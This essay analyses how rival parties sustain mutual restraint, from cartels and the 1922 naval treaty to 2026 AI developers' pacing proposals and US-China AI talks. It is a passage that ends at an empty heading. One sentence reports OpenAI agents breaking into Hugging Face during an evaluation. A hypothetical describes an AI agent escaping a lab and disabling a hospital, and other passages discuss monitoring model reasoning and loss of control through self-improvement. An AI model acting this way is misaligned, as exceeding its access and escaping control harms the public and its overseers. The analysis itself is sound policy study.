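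The two can still avoid a price war if the lower-cost company pays the other to produce nothing. If it pays 3 a year, it keeps 33, which is more than the 32 it would earn in a price war. The other company gets 3 a year instead of nothing, but it could earn 12 once by undercutting the price. The arrangement holds if both companies are patient enough to have a discount factor of at least 0.75, whereas two companies with equal costs need only 0.5.

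The case studies are inconclusive. A low-cost company may be tempted to act alone, but it can also lead a cartel, because it can afford to punish others or absorb a fall in demand. Saudi Arabia played this leading role in OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting states. It cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 2.5 million in the summer of 1985, while other members exceeded their quotas. OPEC's restraint depended on Saudi Arabia's patience, and ended when Saudi Arabia decided that it was losing too much money and raised production. The price of oil then fell by more than half within months.

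The lysine cartel of the 1990s shows how companies with different interests can make compensation work. Two Japanese companies and a South Korean one had supplied most of the lysine, an animal feed additive, until the American company Archer Daniels Midland built a very large plant. In 1992 the producers agreed on prices but not on how much each could sell, and prices soon fell again. The next year they agreed on sales volumes, and each company reported its sales every month to Ajinomoto, the largest Japanese producer. A company that sold more than its share was to buy the difference from those that had sold less. This removed most of the gain from cheating without a price war. The cartel lasted until 1995, when the FBI, which had an informant among Archer Daniels Midland's executives, raided the company's offices.

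### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined unequal limits, compensation in forms other than money, and members with very different governments. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy. At the start of a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 ships if the others made comparable cuts. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy then agreed on limits in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

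| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total instead of 60. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that its delegates had permission to accept 60, so the Americans could hold out for 60 at no risk. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. This made it much harder for either to fight near Japan, so Japan could defend itself just as well with a smaller fleet.

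The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led the Japanese delegation and accepted the ratio because he thought Japan could not win a building race against American industry. Katō Kanji, a vice-admiral on his staff, thought any ratio below 70 percent would leave Japan unable to defend itself. Both wanted a strong Japan and had the same figures, but they disagreed about which danger was greater. The minister prevailed in 1922 and died the following year.

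The limit on battleships held, and the three largest navies started no new ones until 1937, apart from two that the treaty allowed Britain to build. Restraint was weaker where the terms were looser. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so all five navies built cruisers of the maximum size, and some Japanese and Italian ones exceeded it. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer large ones. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got about 70 percent in several categories and equality in submarines, which met some of its complaints about the earlier bargain.

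That concession did not satisfy the treaty's opponents in Japan. Prime Minister Hamaguchi approved the new limits against the advice of the naval general staff, and his critics accused him of infringing on the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the next year. In 1931 the army seized Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. In 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, and party-led governments ended. A new navy minister then forced out the admirals who had supported the treaties. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits ended on the last day of 1936.

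A shift in power may also have contributed. By 1934 Japan had built almost up to its treaty limits, while the United States was well below its own, and in March of that year Congress authorised the navy to catch up. Japan could expect its relative strength to fall, like the declining members in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data. But this was not an obvious reason to leave, because without a treaty the United States could outbuild Japan by even more, which was why Katō Tomosaburō had signed. The decision is better explained by who was judging the figures by then.

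Japan's government already differed greatly from the American and British ones in 1922, since its armed forces reported to the emperor, not the cabinet. That difference did not prevent the treaty, but it left the treaty dependent on a few admirals and civilians who could overrule the others. An initial difference can therefore be harmless for years and still determine how badly a later change damages the coalition.

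### Members chosen for likeness

Studies of existing coalitions cover only the parties that were admitted. In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), the political scientist Christina Davis argues that states choose fellow members of international organisations much as people choose members of a social club. Many organisations have vague entry rules, which leave members free to favour friendly states. She finds that states with shared security interests are more likely to belong to the same organisations, even those that deal with trade or finance.

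Members sometimes relax the rules for political reasons to admit a country whose institutions fit poorly. Poland joined GATT in 1967 although it had a planned economy, in which lower tariffs would hardly have changed what the state bought. Instead of cutting tariffs, it promised to increase its imports from other members by 7 percent a year. Western governments accepted this partly because they hoped to loosen Poland's ties to Moscow.

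When a coalition admits only the unlike states it has good reason to trust, data on its members can hide the harm that difference does. Suppose that 100 like-minded states and 100 unlike ones want to join, and that 90 of the first group would keep the agreement but only 50 of the second. The coalition admits all the like-minded states but only 20 of the unlike ones, and 18 of those 20 keep the agreement. A researcher who studies the members will find that 90 percent of each group complies, and may conclude that difference does no harm, because the data leave out the 80 states that the coalition turned away.

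Exits can also mislead researchers about why a coalition lasted. Suppose that five members' preferred policies sit at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on a scale, and the member at 10 leaves. The remaining four are fairly similar, so a researcher studying the coalition twenty years later may conclude that it lasted because its members were alike, without seeing that the outlier's exit made them so. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that those who stay may find it easier to agree on reforms, which can be true even if the coalition has become too small to achieve its purpose.

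On the available evidence, change after joining predicts exit better than initial difference does. Alliances were more likely to break when members changed after joining, and less likely to break when members began with unequal power. States that leave organisations have often diverged from the other members. Selection may explain part of this contrast. Members screen for the differences they can see at the start, so the most dangerous ones rarely enter the data, but they cannot screen for an election, a coup or a new industry that comes ten years later. The contrast therefore doesn't show that a coalition could safely admit any applicant.

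Selection has less effect on coalitions formed in emergencies, because states then accept partners they would normally refuse. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year alliance in May 1942, and it held while both were fighting Germany. Within three years of victory they were on opposite sides of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union annulled the treaty in 1955, when West Germany joined NATO. The alliance had formally lasted thirteen years, but neither side had relied on it for most of that time.

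## Restraint among AI developers

In 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, began to say publicly that they should slow down together. They call this pacing, the deliberate slowing of growth in AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Like wartime allies, these developers did not choose each other. Any company that builds a good enough model reaches the frontier, so a coalition that wants to limit frontier development needs the cooperation of whichever companies are there.

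### How the developers differ

The companies differ in their stakes, their institutions, and what they say about the danger. The table includes Nvidia because it supplies most of the other companies with chips.

| Company | Main income | Who controls it | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude models | A public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | Proposed pacing |
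| OpenAI | ChatGPT and access to its models | A non-profit foundation | Supported pacing |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Its two founders hold most of the votes | Supported common standards |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Supported pacing but distrusted a joint supervisor |
| Meta | Advertising | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Opposed a common pace |
| Nvidia | Chips | Dispersed shareholders | Wary of a uniform slowdown |

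Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the danger from AI to come soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if current trends lasted another year or two, AI would probably amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to 정 (2026), in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, a Korean report that draws on the Financial Times, Zuckerberg thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe AI. He accepts independent evaluation but not a single pace and set of rules for the whole industry.

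Each of these statements also serves the commercial interests of the company that made it. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race, and Meta is one of its largest customers. Meta wants outside developers to build on its open models, and fears that rules set in advance would favour rich companies with closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from rules that made it harder for challengers to compete.

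The restraint a developer can exercise also depends on whether its model is open or closed. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it or bar its use in certain research, but nobody can do either once anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

The companies also differ in how far they are from the lead. Pacing lets followers catch up, so the leader gives up the most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks a leading company has more influence in moving others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

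### A race with a shared danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more capable company is above the threshold, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

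Until then, a company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits of

exp(α*A* − β*B*), with α > β > 0.

Each unit of a developer's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at rate β. If both developers advance together, each one's profits grow at rate α − β.

Suppose that both start at the safety threshold, that the hazard above it is a constant λ, and that both discount the future at rate *r*. Per unit of today's profit, the two courses are worth:

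- pacing together at speed *g*: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- racing together: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that the companies avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. If the hazard rises as capability moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

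A second cutoff, at (1 − *g*)α, applies to a company slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but its own capability grows more slowly and the rival's does not. It therefore loses growth at the full rate α, and slows down only if the hazard exceeds that loss.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
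|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

If *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *r* = 0.3, all per year, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.25. At a hazard of 0.15, which is about a 14 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing, pacing is worth 5 and racing is worth 4, so both companies would do better by pacing. But if each expects the other to race, both will race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that never does gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. This small loss is enough to deter a company from slowing down first.

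Pacing also depends on where the companies start. In the pacing strategy, the company behind races until it catches up, while the one ahead may race a little further before it waits. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing because waiting would take too long and expose it to too much risk.

The two companies in this model share no values. Each loses when the other improves, and neither cares what a disaster would do to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the companies did care. They hold back because the same disaster would ruin both, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles because each wanted to survive.

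Unequal exposure can therefore do more harm than opposed values. The model doesn't cover this case, but the example above can be extended to it. Suppose one company expects to keep a share *k* of its profits after a disaster and to go on growing as before. Racing is then worth 4 + 6*k* to it, so it prefers to race if *k* is more than a sixth. A company might expect this if it thought the public would blame its rivals.

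### When one company is less worried

Both companies in the model know the same hazard, which is plainly not true of companies in the industry. As a further extension, suppose one company puts the hazard at 0.15 and the other at 0.05. With the same *g* of 0.5 and α − β of 0.2, a company prefers pacing if it puts the hazard above 0.1. The company with the higher estimate values pacing at 5 and racing at 4. The other also values pacing at 5 but values racing at about 6.67, so it races and joint pacing fails.

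A payment from the first company to the second would not help, because the first gains only 1 from pacing while the second expects to lose 1.67. If the second estimated the hazard at 0.08, it would expect to lose only about 0.56, which a payment could cover. Faster safety work could also help. If it raised *g* to 0.75, the threshold would fall to 0.05, just low enough for the less worried company to accept pacing. A company that wants its rivals to slow down may therefore achieve more by improving the safety methods that everyone uses than by arguing about the danger.

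Fudenberg and Koh allow the companies' profits to differ. For hazards that never rise above the upper cutoff, they show that the threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing if and only if each company prefers pacing to racing at every level of capability they will reach. The company less willing to pace therefore determines whether pacing can be sustained. With more than two companies the problem is probably worse, because one company racing is enough to advance the frontier.

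### Hidden models

A company usually tests and uses a new model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay by assuming that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed lag. As in the repeated game, slow detection makes breaking the arrangement more tempting, and here the company that breaks it also keeps the lead it has built.

In the example with a hazard of 0.15, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.12, the limit falls to about 8 months, so companies that are less worried need to know more about each other. No amount of openness sustains pacing if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, while pacing can last at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

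The example probably understates the harm of secrecy. It assumes that a hidden model creates no risk until its release, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

AI companies complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether their rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said this of their own company in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

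One remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's. Fudenberg and Koh expect this to shorten the lag, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised it. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, in order to protect their intellectual property, much as states protected military secrets from arms inspectors.

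### Races that somebody wins

Values matter more if one company can win outright. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in 2016. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and more safety makes the team slower. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The number *e*, called enmity, is how much a team would mind a rival's victory.

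Suppose two teams are racing to build AI and both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. The follower will do so if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to it of letting the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/*e* if it is to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With the same lead, if each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader takes no risk.

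Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh found that such knowledge helps. The findings differ because each team in Armstrong's 2016 model chooses only once. Nobody can respond to a breach, so learning that the race is close only makes it riskier. In a longer race, a company that knows its rivals' capabilities can respond when one of them speeds up.

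AI developers seem to be partly in a repeated competition and partly in a one-time race. They sell competing products year after year, but some also talk as if one victory would be decisive. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### From a company's own pledge to a joint one

Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint by a single company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

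The change fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company would gladly slow down with others but does worse by slowing down alone. It also shows that a voluntary promise may be worth little once keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, since the company could rewrite it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assess and reduce severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Companies that refuse must still obey the act, so their duties under it do not depend on goodwill. But most of the large signatories had already published safety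 policies, and the code does not limit how fast companies may develop AI.

The calls for pacing began with employees. In July 2026, 1,386 people who worked at frontier developers signed an open letter, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing a three-step plan. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the steps as outside evaluators in each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to bring in authoritarian governments. Altman agreed, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, voiced support.

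The agreement was looser than it sounded. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported Altman as saying that pacing would not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk supported a slower pace but distrusted a joint body led by the large companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing such a body, according to 정. It would resemble the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it, and experts would evaluate the riskiest models.

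OpenAI also acted alone when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included both the companies that wanted pacing and the two that had objected. Like many treaties, the accord attracted more signatories by requiring less of them, leaving out the issues that divided the companies. It relies on internal controls and outside audits, and Zuckerberg had never opposed independent evaluation. It also has no legal force, though according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called it "morally binding".

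### The proposals of November 2026

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that companies could measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. He uses the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

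OpenAI published its own scores to start the comparison. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives these stages:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold fluent conversations |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could usefully reason in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Models had transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
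| 0.68 to 0.70 | More such abilities, though OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor models better. For example, they could wait for a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thinks this is urgent because AI could speed up advances in training as soon as 2027.

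A limit on perplexity would be a number, like the limits in arms treaties, but it would cover only part of a model's ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from letting models reason at length. Developers could therefore have kept to a perplexity limit agreed in 2023 while their models became far more capable.

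Companies also split text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which no rival can use. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki's post lists several of these weaknesses. The article found no other developer that had agreed to the plan. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would check whether a company had reached the milestone.

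OpenAI's publication of the graph may matter more than the limit. The graph includes an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, so rivals learned something they could not have seen from OpenAI's products. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this shortens the lag. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing the graph, but this does not oblige it to publish the next score.

Altman and Brockman's more general statement of 30 November calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because humans might lose control even of a system that shares their aims. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and they favour using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds.

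On the same day, Amodei published the second part of his essay and asked for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess the risks of a model when they begin to train it and use it internally, as well as when they release it, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and an authority could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
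- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the authority could extend the wait.
- The authority could also stop training or release if a model reached a given capability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. If AI tools let a company build a successor in 30 days, a 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 90 days, and the company would produce about four generations a year instead of twelve. If a successor takes 180 days to build, the same wait lengthens the cycle by only a third. The rule would therefore slow development little while people still do most of the work, and more as AI takes over that work. It would also slow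 the leading company most, since a follower would not be using a model that advanced the frontier.

Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, also published an essay in November. According to Asianet Newsable, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He called for urgent progress on safety and security but, as far as that report shows, proposed no rule that would bind Meta. His essay suggests that Meta's managers may be closer to Amodei's view of the danger than the company's position in September implied. However, Meta's share structure gives Zuckerberg the final say.

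| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six signatories | No particular activity | Nobody |
| Pachocki | Developers that agree | Training past a set perplexity before monitoring improves | Not stated |
| Altman and Brockman | Developers that adopt the standards | Passing capability thresholds without safeguards, and how far AI may exceed people | Not stated |
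| Amodei | All US companies at or near the frontier | Unsafe training and release, and the use of new models to build the next | A public authority |
| Wang | Nobody | Nothing specific | Nobody |

Only Amodei's plan would bind a company that disagreed with it. The OpenAI proposals need the consent of every important developer, including the least worried, so they face the problem in the example with hazards of 0.15 and 0.05. Amodei's plan needs the consent of Congress instead, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

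### Who would write the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, has warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. He thinks large AI companies could use safety as a pretext for rules that favour them. Their lobbying gives some support to this worry. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying the federal government, about three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about twice as much.

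Smaller competitors make a similar complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the standards and the speed limit for everyone. The founder of a video start-up, quoted by the partisan site Freedom Bunker in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), said that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down.

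Motives are hard to establish because a company that feared a disaster and one that wanted protection from competition would both ask for rules that bind their rivals. The content of the rules is better evidence. Amodei's principles apply only at or near the frontier, so they would not apply to a small company until it had almost caught up. His waiting period would also hurt Anthropic more than most, since Claude writes over 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. He opposes letting a federal law displace stricter state laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. But audits and evaluators cost a start-up near the frontier a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic.

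A private agreement would also be subject to antitrust law. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products appears to be one. A safety purpose may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a group of competitors could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

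The practices that helped price-fixing cartels last, such as monthly reports to each other and compensation for lost sales, are the riskiest for AI developers to copy under antitrust law. Amodei suggested that the government give the companies a waiver. Gomez opposed this, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. He may be right about some measures, since a company can usually slow down, invite evaluators or publish its perplexity scores without agreeing on anything with a rival. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need a contract either, because each only responds to what it sees the other do. But they already know where the safety threshold lies, and real companies would have to settle that. A law like the one Amodei wants would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

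### Delays and releases

Anthropic has also restrained itself. It moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the next generation, with an exemption for safety research. If each generation otherwise took 30 days, a 14-day wait would still allow about eight generations a year, twice as many as the 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require.

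Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how long the delay really was, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started and whether it was ready to.

The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after September, and that both replied that they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it first sold shares to the public. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

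A release does not necessarily contradict a promise of pacing, because it spreads an existing capability rather than speeding up the training of a new one. But releases also fund the next round of training and show rivals what they have to match. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* had reported in the summer that sceptics saw Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy. They have little reason to change their minds when a company issues warnings and sells new models in the same month.

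Public promises may still gain some legal force. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. If the state wins, developers will have more reason to keep their promises, and perhaps also to make fewer. Anthropic has promised that in January 2027 it will postpone training again if its safety and security work is not far enough along.

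## Agreements on AI among governments and regulators

A law like the one Amodei wants would bind only companies that operate in the United States, and American officials already cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down. Restraint among frontier developers therefore depends partly on what governments can promise each other. Nearly all these developers are American or Chinese, but other countries make the chips, host data centres or regulate markets where the developers want to sell.

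### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

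The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments. In those few weeks, both changed their beliefs about the danger but not their aims.

At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and announced that both leaders would use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The following Monday, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.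 He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

The two governments have therefore agreed to meet while disagreeing about what the meetings are for, much as Sunstein's judges agree on a result and leave the reasons open. The difference in names may matter more once something goes wrong. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to stay silent could argue that an accident with a less capable system was not a "super intelligence" incident.

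Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, but should have no illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Xi called for coordination against AI risks, but his foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

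American officials have publicly ruled out more than Chinese ones. They reject any global regulator, and Bessent insists that the United States must stay ahead. In *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*, Frudd (2026) reports that Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". China supports global rules in principle, but it opposes the chip controls and has not publicly offered to slow its own developers. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

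That leaves dangers that would hurt both countries and that neither could use to get ahead in the race. Bessent's examples were AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly found common ground because each wanted to survive. Unlike their treaties, which limited launchers, the new dialogue has not yet set any limits.

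### Warning a rival about an accident

To use an incident channel, a government must admit a failure to its main rival. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and shuts down a hospital in the rival country. If the first government says nothing, the rival may trace the damage and treat it as an attack. Suppose being mistaken for an attacker would do the first government 100 units of harm, and a warning would prevent this but do 10 units of harm by revealing a weakness. The first government should then warn its rival whenever it thinks the chance of being traced and misunderstood is above 10 percent.

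A more secretive government might rate the harm to itself from giving a warning at 30 and stay silent until the chance exceeded 30 percent. When the chance fell between the two governments' thresholds, one would report its accidents and the other would not, and the first might soon feel exploited. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. In the example, better protection would reduce the harm of giving a warning for both governments.

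Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents, since it can't share information about incidents it hasn't heard of. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but the US has no equivalent federal law. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Chinese officials may therefore learn of some accidents sooner than American officials do, but American newspapers are more likely to report on them.

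The two governments must also agree on which AI incidents warrant a warning. Triolo suggests including any unauthorised access by an AI agent to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold would produce more warnings and reveal more about both countries' laboratories, while a high one might exclude the most instructive near misses.

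A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Human control of military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, the two governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks.

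Bessent described the understanding in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first description would cover a small drone choosing a target, but the second might not. It is also unclear what involvement means. It could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches on a system that then picks its own targets for a week. Because the understanding has no written text, each government can adopt whichever reading suits it.

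Neither side could easily catch the other cheating, because a missile looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program decided to launch it. In the repeated game described earlier, a breach that nobody notices brings no punishment, so restraint lasts only if each side would hold back even without the threat of punishment. Such restraint is plausible for nuclear weapons, since no leader wants a program to start a war that would destroy the country.

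The temptation to rely on AI is greater in ordinary combat, where the faster side may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. He also warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, so that a human would be involved but decide very little. The United States faces the same temptation, and in September its defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

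### Who signs, and what they sign

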